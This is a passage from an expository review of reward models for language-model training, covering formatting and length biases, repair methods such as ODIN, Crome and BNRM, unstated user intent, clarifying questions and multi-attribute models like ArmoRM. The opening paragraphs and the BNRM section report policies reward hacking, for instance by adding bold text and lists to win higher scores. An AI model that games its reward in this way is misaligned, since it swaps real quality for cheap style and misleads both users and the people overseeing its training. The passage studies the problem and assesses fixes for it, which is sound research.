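Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model with both biases, and the policies used more bold text and lists than the model they started from. The increase was greater when the policy kept writing new responses for the reward model to score than when it learned from one fixed batch. This fits the usual account of reward hacking, since adding bold text is much easier than improving an answer.

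The evidence that RM-Bench scores predict the quality of a trained policy is much weaker. Liu, Yao and colleagues used four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and four policies trained against them with PPO. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation with policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench accuracy and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench.

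Four models and three task areas give only 12 data points. Even if all 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for the first correlation and from about −0.4 to 0.7 for the second. These intervals overlap too much to tell which benchmark predicts better. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code is usually written in a consistent style. That is plausible, but with so few points the choice of measure could have changed the result. Higher hard accuracy on chat was also associated with policies that relied less on style, but among only four models.

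### Repairs that keep one score

One way to reduce the bias is to give the reward model a second output during training and discard it afterwards. ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for length. One head is meant to capture quality and the other length, and their sum has to predict the human choices. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting by adding this penalty to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

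penalty = λ × (|corr(quality score, feature count)| − corr(style score, feature count))

Here, *corr* is the correlation across a batch of responses, and the feature count might be the number of bold words. The penalty pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with the feature and the style score to be highly correlated with it. The style head can then account for choices that depended on formatting, so the quality head doesn't have to. Only the quality score is needed after training.

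Bold text appears in few responses, which at first made the correlation unstable and the reward model less accurate. Grouping the pairs that contained bold text and skipping the penalty for batches without it solved this. Applying the method to both bold text and lists reduced the rate of choosing bold text from 89% to 50.5%, and the rate of choosing lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved, apart from a drop of 1.1 points in ordinary chat. Deleting every pair with either feature also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories.

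This repair works only for features that developers think to count. It also removes the correlation between a feature and the score even when that correlation is justified. If complex questions need longer answers, a quality score with no correlation to length will be wrong about some of those answers.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents *Crome*, a method that changes the training pairs and doesn't require a list of misleading features. A language model first identifies the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to make it better or worse on one of them, which creates a new preference pair. These pairs supply the controlled differences that ordinary preference data often lacks.

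Crome also takes two existing responses, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither response answers the new question, so the remaining differences between them should not affect the score. The loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ × [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

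Crome raised the average RewardBench accuracy of a scalar reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. Most of the improvement came from safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. RRM, a simpler method of adding training pairs, averaged 83.5% and beat Crome on difficult chat prompts, 69.2% to 65.8%. When each reward model picked from 32 responses, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the ordinary model's in 45% of cases and worse in 22%. These results are encouraging, but GPT-4 has its own format biases, and RewardBench, unlike RM-Bench, does not systematically set style against correctness.

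Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how the reward model computes its score. The weighted sum in an ordinary scalar model can include negative weights. Their model, BNRM, first converts the internal features into factors that cannot be negative, most of which should be close to zero for any one response. It then multiplies each factor by a weight that also cannot be negative, and adds up the results:

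reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ

θ is how strongly a factor is present in the response and Φ is its weight across all responses. The model is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ, starting from the assumption that most are small. A factor has to help explain many choices to earn a substantial weight, which is meant to suppress misleading cues.

A low correlation between length and score is not enough to show that a reward model has stopped favouring style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, BNRM reduced this correlation from 0.488 to 0.123. However, the published averages imply that its accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still well below guessing, while its accuracy on easy pairs rose from 76.4% to 82.9%. The gap between easy and hard pairs therefore grew slightly. The correlation may have fallen sharply without a similar gain in accuracy because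 it pools responses to different prompts, whereas accuracy depends on comparing two responses to the same prompt.

The gains for trained policies also appear to be overstated. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over two starting models on eight tests, but averaging the scores they list for each model gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Much of the first gain comes from a trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the increase may be due more to how it presented its answers. Two human experts preferred the first policy in 51% of comparisons and its starting model in 31%, but they judged only 50 pairs.

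Developers can also keep the same training pairs and change the weight of each one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each pair would affect the reward model's loss on easy, normal and hard RM-Bench pairs. They then chose weights intended to make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and retrained it. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The researchers used RM-Bench to set the weights, so it is not an independent test of them. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

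Normal accuracy fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The new weights made the reward model rely less on style but did not help it find errors when style gave no clue. Removing a bias is a separate task from improving the underlying judgement, and in these results only the best Skywork model made large progress on both.

### When style is what the user wants

Style is a large part of quality in a poem or short story, so a reward model for such writing needs to account for it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced *WritingPreferenceBench*, which tests whether reward models can distinguish good writing from merely competent writing. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs of responses in English and 600 in Chinese, across genres such as fiction, poetry and advertising. The researchers removed responses with factual or serious grammatical errors, then had trained annotators rate the rest from 0 to 3 for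 creative quality. They kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and the scores differed by at least 1 point.

Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Ordinary language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. One judge trained to reason before giving its verdict, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8% on the English pairs. The paper concludes that judging creative writing may require written reasoning.

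That conclusion rests heavily on one model. Two other judges trained to reason scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, depending on the language, and the best scalar model also scored 62.6% in English. One of the four scalar models was designed for mathematics. Its English results are almost identical to those of another scalar model in all eight genre groups, which suggests a copying error. The lengths of the preferred English responses also varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the responses were less closely matched in length than the benchmark's design implies.

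A later comparison found a much lower score for what appears to be the same model on the same benchmark. Wang and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, report 52.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 and 63.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The Chinese pairs cannot explain the difference, because the original results would still average about 79% with them included. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 81.8% is weak evidence that written reasoning solves the problem.

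The problem persists in better general reward models. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models on subjective, everyday requests. Their scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%, but on the subjective requests they all scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. The seven included the Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's hard pairs before reversed labels were added.

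Part of this limit comes from disagreement among the people who supplied the labels. The leaderboard paper cites an earlier finding that human annotators agree on only 70% to 80% of such preferences. A reward model with no information about whose preferences it is predicting cannot do much better than that, however well it identifies good writing. WritingPreferenceBench reduces this problem by keeping only pairs on which most annotators agreed, so low scores on it are stronger evidence of shortcomings in the reward models themselves.

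## Intent that the prompt does not state

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to shorten a long rejection email to a job applicant. The manager also wants the email to stay kind but doesn't say so. Response A reads, "We have filled the position and will not be taking your application further." Response B reads, "Thank you for coming to meet us. We have offered the position to someone else, but we enjoyed talking with you and hope you will apply again." The table shows an invented value for each response under two readings of the request.

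| Reading of the request | Value of A | Value of B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| As short as possible | 2 | 1 | A |
| Short but still kind | 0 | 3 | B |

The wish for kindness is an example of *implicit intent*, something the user wants but the prompt doesn't state. A reward model can wrongly rank A first for at least three reasons. Its score may hardly depend on the prompt. It may lack context that would show what the user wants, such as the fact that the applicant already works for the company. Or some of the raters who labelled its training data may have assumed that kindness mattered, and others that only length did. Training can make a reward model rely more on the prompt, but it can't supply context that neither the prompt nor the training data contains.

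### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

In a preference dataset, each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. A reward model can therefore lower its training loss by learning which responses look better in general, without learning how the prompt affects which response is better. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested for this in QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. They replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and measured the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. On both datasets tested, the gaps stayed centred on their original values.

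This is not always a mistake. A clear response is better than a muddled one for almost any prompt, and if the prompt has nothing to do with either response, there is no correct gap between their scores. It is harmful when a different prompt should reverse the ranking but doesn't.

Mao and colleagues split the gap into a *prompt-free* part, which depends only on the two responses, and a *prompt-related* part, which is whatever remains. The prompt-free part is the number D for which

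average over plausible prompts of σ(gap − D) = ½

Suppose that two prompts are equally likely to have led to a pair of responses, and that the first response leads by 3 under one prompt and by 1 under the other. D is then 2. Subtracting it leaves leads of +1 and −1, which correspond to preference probabilities of 73% and 27%. These average 50%, so what remains favours neither response unless the prompt is specified. With real data, the researchers weight each prompt by how likely it is to produce the two responses, then find D by trial and error, without needing a second reward model.

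They use D to decide which pairs to train on. If the chosen response already has a large prompt-free lead, more training on that pair would mostly strengthen the shortcut, so the method sets the pair aside and may return to it later. To test this, they took preference pairs from Reddit and added a copy of half of them with the labels reversed. The prompt in each copy also asked for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever justified the reversed label. Only a reward model that uses the prompt can fit both versions. Ordinary training on the mixture reached 46.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The new method avoided most of that drop, reaching 51.6% on the mixture.

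On ordinary preference data, the method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B from 72% to 82%. RRM, the data-augmentation method that Srivastava and colleagues also compared against, reached 77%. The gains are large, but RewardBench doesn't change the prompt while keeping the responses fixed, so they don't show directly that the model relies more on the prompt.

A more extreme test is to delete the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. Average accuracy on four tests was 66.5% when the reward model was given the problem and 66.1% when it wasn't, compared with 64.4% without any selection. Deleting the problem removed less than a fifth of the gain from selection. However, a worked solution tends to repeat the problem's numbers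 and goal, so much of the problem can be recovered from it. Changing the numbers in the problem so that it no longer matched the solution altered the scores far more than deletion did, so the reward model evidently used the problem when it was present.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

If a response does what the user asked, a reader should be able to work out the request from it. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training signal in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They collect four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, three of them from different language models. The four responses vary in length and tone, so what they have in common should mostly reflect the request.

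A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues used to find features in preference data, converts each response into a long list of features, of which 192 are active. A linear decoder learns to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. The *recovery score*, which the researchers call the Semantic Alignment Score, is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. A low score means that the decoder can predict the prompt's embedding accurately from the response's features.

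The decoder then stays fixed while the reward model trains on preference pairs with this loss:

loss = −log σ([r(chosen) − r(rejected)] + k × [s(chosen) − s(rejected)])

Here r is the reward, s is the recovery score and k sets the strength of the adjustment. In the earlier example, the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, for an ordinary loss of 0.31. If the chosen response also reveals the prompt better, the second bracket is negative. An adjustment of −1, for example, raises the loss to 0.69, and training pushes harder to widen the gap between the two scores. If the chosen response reveals the prompt less well and the adjustment is +1, the loss falls to 0.13 and the pair has less influence on training. In the ideal case, the finished reward model scores each response at its ordinary reward minus k × s. The decoder is then no longer needed, because the model's score already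 includes the penalty.

The recovery score is a very poor predictor of human choices. The researchers tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety. They also had a language model rewrite each chosen response to be longer or more flattering while keeping its content. The decoder ranked the original above the rewrite 87.7% of the time, but ranked the chosen response above the rejected one only 48.7% of the time.

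This is probably because both responses in a typical pair address the prompt, and one is chosen because it is more accurate or useful. The recovery score doesn't check facts, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. It also penalises good refusals, since a refusal reveals less about a harmful request than an answer would. The researchers switch off the adjustment when the chosen response has a much worse recovery score than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of the training data. They regard the near-chance result as a strength, because it shows that the score adds something the labels don't contain. That is fair, but it also means the score can only supplement the labels.

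The new method raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. Most of the gain came from reasoning, which rose from 82.9% to 89.9%, while safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the method scored 2.1 points higher than ordinary training but slightly lower than RRM, and safety fell by 4.2 points. The gain in best-of-8 selection was small. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the uncorrected rate did not change.

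A more relevant test compared two long rewrites of the same response, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9B reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50% of the time, and the new model did so 64.2% of the time. This is good evidence that ordinary training can leave a reward model insensitive to the request, and that the recovery score helps.

The method would probably not help the manager. Both emails are shortened rejections, so a decoder could recover the request about equally well from either. The target is an embedding of the prompt, and the prompt doesn't mention kindness. The method reinforces what the prompt contains rather than inferring what it leaves out.

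### When the context is missing

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat the prompt as partial evidence about what the user wants. The value of a response is its value in each possible context, weighted by how likely that context is given the prompt. If 80% of people who send the manager's request want a kind email, B's lead over A is

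0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 2.2

They prove that the error in an estimated lead is at most the sum of two terms:

Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|

Here z is a context, p(z) is its true probability, and Δ(z) is the true lead in that context. Hats mark the reward model's estimates. The first sum is the error in judging the responses once the context is known, and the second is the error in guessing the context.

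Suppose that a reward model judges both readings of the manager's request perfectly but behaves as if only 20% of people wanted kindness. It gives B a lead of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2 and so picks A. The first sum is zero, so better judgement of emails would not reduce the error. The second sum is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is the whole error.

To measure the first kind of error, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each prompt comes with two responses and two contexts, and the better response depends on the context. A context is either a criterion, which says what the response should contain, or a scenario, which describes the user's situation. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay on nutrition and history is better in one context, and an essay on economics is better in the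 other. People agreed with the dataset's labels for the better response in at least 95% of a sample of 100.

| Evaluator | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B, reward model | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM 7B, reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral RM 7B after training on RPR and other data | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

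Accuracy in the column without context has to be close to 50%, because each response is right half the time. The other columns show that even scalar reward models can use context. For the models not trained on RPR, accuracy was 10 to 15 points lower with scenarios. A scenario describes the user's situation, but the evaluator must work out what that implies for the response, so this drop is some of the closest evidence on implicit intent. Training on RPR nearly removed the drop, although the same generator produced the training and test scenarios.

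The models could still disregard an unusual context. When the researchers added an instruction to rate bad responses highly, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept picking the normally better response 86.5% of the time on one benchmark. The reward model trained on RPR did so 29.3% of the time on that benchmark, but 51.8% of the time on conversations from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena).

Guessing the context appears to be harder than using it. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, GPT-4 wrote a likely context after seeing the prompt and both responses. Adding this context raised the RPR-trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but that figure is inflated because a context written with knowledge of the choice can give the answer away.

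A user's earlier choices can be a better source of unstated intent. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. The reward model matched 52.8% of these choices on average without a profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real users are presumably less consistent than a language model following a short description.

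*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested newer reward models on a wider range of preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in aspects of style such as formality, conciseness or technical level. They then wrote a prompt to suit each response. For a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

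Each response is right for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and ranked the four responses the same way each time would get 50% of pairs right and pick the best of the four 25% of the time. The highest pairwise accuracy among 24 evaluators was 70.0%, from the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model. The highest accuracy at picking the best of four was 49.3%, from a 235-billion-parameter judge that ranked all four together. The Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had done well on RM-Bench's hard pairs but got 68.0% of pairs right here, so spotting errors behind good formatting and adapting to a user's preferences are evidently separate skills.

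The 235-billion-parameter judge gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the best scalar model. But high consistency alone is not enough, because a model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

RMGAP's prompts state the preference, either directly or by describing a situation. Low scores therefore show that reward models make too little use of what the prompt contains, but give little evidence of how the models handle preferences that the user leaves out.

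### When raters fill the gap differently

Raters also have to guess what the user wanted. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of responses. Leaving out cases with only slight preferences, it found that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. In 20% of cases from MultiPref and 22% from HelpSteer2, the prompt had more than one valid reading and the responses followed different ones. For example, one prompt was only "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response was a prose introduction written as the server, and the other showed a command line ready for input.

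One fifth is probably an underestimate of how often missing information mattered. Zhang and colleagues count disagreements about length separately, at 38% and 44% in the two datasets, and disagreements about technical depth at 10% in both. Some of these are differences in taste, but a user who asks what Schrödinger's cat is without saying how much physics they know has also left out information that determines the best answer. Outright errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24% of disagreements, so it would be a mistake to treat most disagreement as careless labelling.

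Reward models learn little of this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was 1.34, slightly larger than for disagreements overall. A policy trained against such a model would learn one reading of an ambiguous request almost as firmly as a preference that all annotators shared.

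If most raters assumed the manager cared only about length, pooling their labels would favour A, as it favoured brief answers in the earlier example. Pitis and colleagues suggest spending some of the annotation budget on context. A rater who notes "I assumed the sender wants to stay on good terms" provides a label that a reward model can apply to other requests and an example from which it can learn to infer context.

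### Tests of implicit intent itself

Very little research tests reward models on implicit intent directly. A good test would collect requests from real users, ask them separately what they wanted, and check whether the reward model, given only the request, picked the response that met the unstated wish. RPR and RMGAP both put the information that determines which response is better into the input, and language models wrote most of their content.

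More direct evidence comes from tests of agents, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks set on a phone or similar device. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user would obviously not want to lose active projects or files without a backup, and the agent can check for these before deleting anything. An agent passes a task only if it meets every unstated requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks.

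The researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they made easy tasks harder until a model failed, so that figure doesn't mean that agents misread half of ordinary requests. Newer models may also do better. More importantly, the study did not test any reward models, which usually see only a prompt and a response, whereas an agent can look for clues. The study does show that models which follow explicit instructions well can still miss unstated ones.

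### Asking the user

Sometimes the best way to handle an incomplete request is to ask a question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best response after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the best response now.

If there is an 80% chance that the manager wants kindness, sending B without asking is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, so asking adds only 0.2 and may not be worth the interruption. If the chance is 25%, A and B are each worth 1.5 and asking first is worth 2.25, so asking adds 0.75.

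The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to ask such questions before writing a description for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and gave the model a short request based on the rest. A second language model simulated the user and answered its questions using the full description. The reward was the share of removed details that appeared in the final description. Because the researchers had removed the details, they knew exactly what the request left out, which is rarely possible with human preference data.

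With one question allowed per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details on held-out images, compared with 27.7% before training. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 13.6%, slightly less than the 14.8% before training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. The questions also became longer, and when the model could decide when to stop, it tended to stop too early.

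The benefit also appeared in a study with 76 people, where the trained model produced images closer to the ones participants were trying to match, with fewer questions and in less time. It is less clear whether the method works as well for writing or advice, because users may not know what they want until they see a draft.

An evaluator that sees only one exchange could discourage clarifying questions, since they contain none of the work the user requested. In an existing benchmark that uses language models as judges, Zhang and colleagues found cases where the judge unfairly penalised a model for asking about an ambiguous prompt. Training a policy against that judge would encourage it to guess what the user meant instead of asking.

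## Models that score each attribute separately

A multi-attribute reward model scores each aspect of quality separately, so developers can see which aspect lowered the overall score and change its weight. This is useful only if each score measures the aspect it is named after.

### Learning from ratings

Preference pairs can't directly teach a model what score to give for correctness or verbosity, so multi-attribute models learn from ratings instead. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA dataset of about 37,000 responses. Human annotators rated each one from 0 to 4 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. NVIDIA collected the ratings because existing preference datasets didn't record what made one response more helpful than another.

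The design is that of a scalar reward model, except that the final layer computes one weighted sum per attribute. The attributes share the rest of the network and differ only in these last weights. Training minimises the squared error between predictions and ratings:

loss = (p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here p is a predicted rating, y is the annotators' rating and k is the number of attributes. Suppose annotators rated a response 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3 and 1.5. The loss is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and most of the correction goes to the correctness prediction.

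*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) describes an early alternative, Fine-Grained RLHF, in which feedback identifies the type and location of each error. A HelpSteer rating of 2 for correctness, by contrast, doesn't show which sentence was false. The paper argues that one reward for a whole response is too sparse a signal when the text is long. People also find it hard to compare two responses with different mixtures of faults.

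### ArmoRM and its gating network

To choose between responses or train a policy, developers have to combine the attribute scores into one number. The simplest way is a fixed weighted sum, but this gives safety the same weight in a mathematics problem as in a question about explosives. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which chooses new weights for every prompt.

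ArmoRM predicts 19 attributes from eight datasets, but the attributes cover fewer than 19 distinct aspects. Helpfulness appears twice, rated by people in HelpSteer and by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. Several other outputs are overall quality scores. Wang and colleagues kept similar attributes separate because the raters had followed different instructions. They rescaled all ratings to a range of 0 to 1. No response had ratings for all 19 attributes, so they computed the loss only on the available ratings.

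The researchers took a scalar reward model that another team had trained on preference pairs, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer to the ratings. ArmoRM therefore computes its attribute scores from a representation that preference training had already shaped, much as the probes in MRMBench do.

Most of these scores rose with verbosity. To counter this, the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

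adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They choose λ separately for each attribute so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.5 for correctness. A long answer with a correctness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.6 drops to 0.5. A short answer with scores of 0.7 and 0.1 drops only to 0.65 and moves ahead. Like the similar repair for scalar models, this correction penalises length even when the question called for it.

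A small neural network, the *gating network*, then reads the representation of the prompt and outputs one weight per attribute. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The final reward is

reward = g₁(prompt) × adjusted score₁ + … + g₁₉(prompt) × adjusted score₁₉

where g is the weight. Suppose a user asks about mixing two cleaning products. A detailed answer has adjusted scores of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and a cautious answer has 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, the detailed answer wins by 0.78 to 0.58. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the cautious one wins by 0.78 to 0.48.

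The gating network trains on about a million preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the rest of the model stays frozen. The training data doesn't specify the correct weights, so the network learns whatever weights best reproduce the recorded choices.

Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to compare the full model with a version that applied the same weights to every prompt. The overall score in the table also includes some older test sets at half weight.

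| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model that ArmoRM was built on | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| ArmoRM with gating | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

Splitting the score into attributes and recombining them with fixed weights gained 1.3 points, and letting the weights depend on the prompt gained another 4.1. The gating network that sets those weights helps, but the gain may not come from the named attributes, because the network is also a flexible final stage trained on a million preference pairs of its own. A fairer control would have given the scalar model the same pairs and an equally flexible final stage. The researchers also didn't test the model without the verbosity correction.

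The advantage is much smaller on RM-Bench, which sets correctness against style. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 67.8% for ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues report 67.0% for FsfairX, which appears to be the scalar model ArmoRM was built on. ArmoRM did better on hard pairs, 50.1% to 43.3%, and worse on easy ones, 82.5% to 86.5%. A penalty on verbosity would produce this pattern. When the styles matched, ArmoRM was 0.5 points behind, so it was no better at finding errors. The penalty did not help with formatting either, since both models almost always chose the bold version in the earlier test of bold text.

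### How distinct the attributes are

*HelpSteer2* (2024), the successor to HelpSteer, has ratings of about 20,000 responses on the same five attributes. The table shows how strongly helpfulness correlates with each of the other four attributes in the two datasets.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
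| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.94 means that correctness and helpfulness are almost the same measurement in this dataset. If both sets of ratings had the same average and spread, a model that predicted correctness perfectly and gave the same score for helpfulness would have 11% of the squared error on helpfulness of a model that always guessed the average. Low error on both attributes is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned two different things.

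The correlation may be genuine, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful. It may also arise because annotators who like a response give it high marks for everything. Researchers can't separate these explanations using the ratings alone. As with accuracy and polish in preference pairs, they need responses that do well on one attribute but not the other, such as an accurate answer to the wrong question or a useful draft with one wrong date.

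A low correlation between attributes doesn't prove that they were measured separately either. Coherence predicts helpfulness less well in HelpSteer2 because stronger language models wrote the responses and nearly all were coherent, so their coherence ratings varied little. The drop for verbosity is more useful, because it means annotators rated longer responses as hardly more helpful, and a reward model trained on their ratings is less likely to favour length.

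### Ratings and preference pairs on the same data

Attribute models and scalar models usually learn from different datasets, so comparisons between them can't separate the effect of the label type from the effect of the data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by collecting preferences for the response pairs in HelpSteer2. Annotators first rated each response on the five attributes, then chose between the two on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" and wrote their reasons. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, leaving about 7,000.

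The preference labels and helpfulness ratings contained much the same information. The strength and direction of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record such small differences.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in several ways. They used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for some models and, for others, multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. A strength of 3 would raise an ordinary loss of about 0.31 to about 0.94.

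| Training labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preference pairs, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Preference pairs, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

Training on four more attributes did not improve the model overall. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower, a difference too small to show that the extra attributes did harm, and it did better on hard chat prompts (85.5 to 84.2). Wang and colleagues suggest that the attributes may conflict during training. The single-output model also needs no weights to combine attributes. Correctness tracks helpfulness closely in these ratings, so it isn't surprising that a separate correctness output added little.

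Ratings and preferences worked about equally well once the preference model could use the strength of each choice. Training a model with a single output on one kind of label and then the other worked better still, and extrapolating the parameter changes from the second stage raised the score to 94.1.

The annotators' written reasons were less useful. A judge trained to write such reasons before its verdict scored 88.1, and one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The researchers caution that the dataset is small and that the annotators wrote in free form, so more structured reasons might work better.

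Rating models have the practical advantage that their scores stay on the scale of the training data, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 means mostly helpful. A developer can therefore discard every response that scores below a chosen threshold. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, and the best preference model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

### Whether a correctness score detects errors

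NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the models trained on HelpSteer2, has separate outputs for correctness and verbosity. Liu and colleagues tested whether these outputs work independently by plotting the two scores for each of the concise and detailed answers in RM-Bench. Ideally, right answers would score higher than wrong ones on correctness regardless of length, and detailed answers would score higher than concise ones on verbosity whether or not they were right.

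The correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only for safety, where one response typically refuses a request and the other complies, so the two look very different. In mathematics and code, where a wrong answer may differ from a right one by a single step, the scores overlapped heavily. The "correctness" score evidently responds much more to harmful content than to a mistake in a calculation.

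A plot that pools many problems can exaggerate the failure. If right answers to difficult problems score lower than wrong answers to easy ones, the two groups of points overlap even if the model ranks the answers to each problem correctly. However, the model's accuracy on individual pairs was also much lower for mathematics (59.8%) and code (59.4%) than for safety (87.5%).

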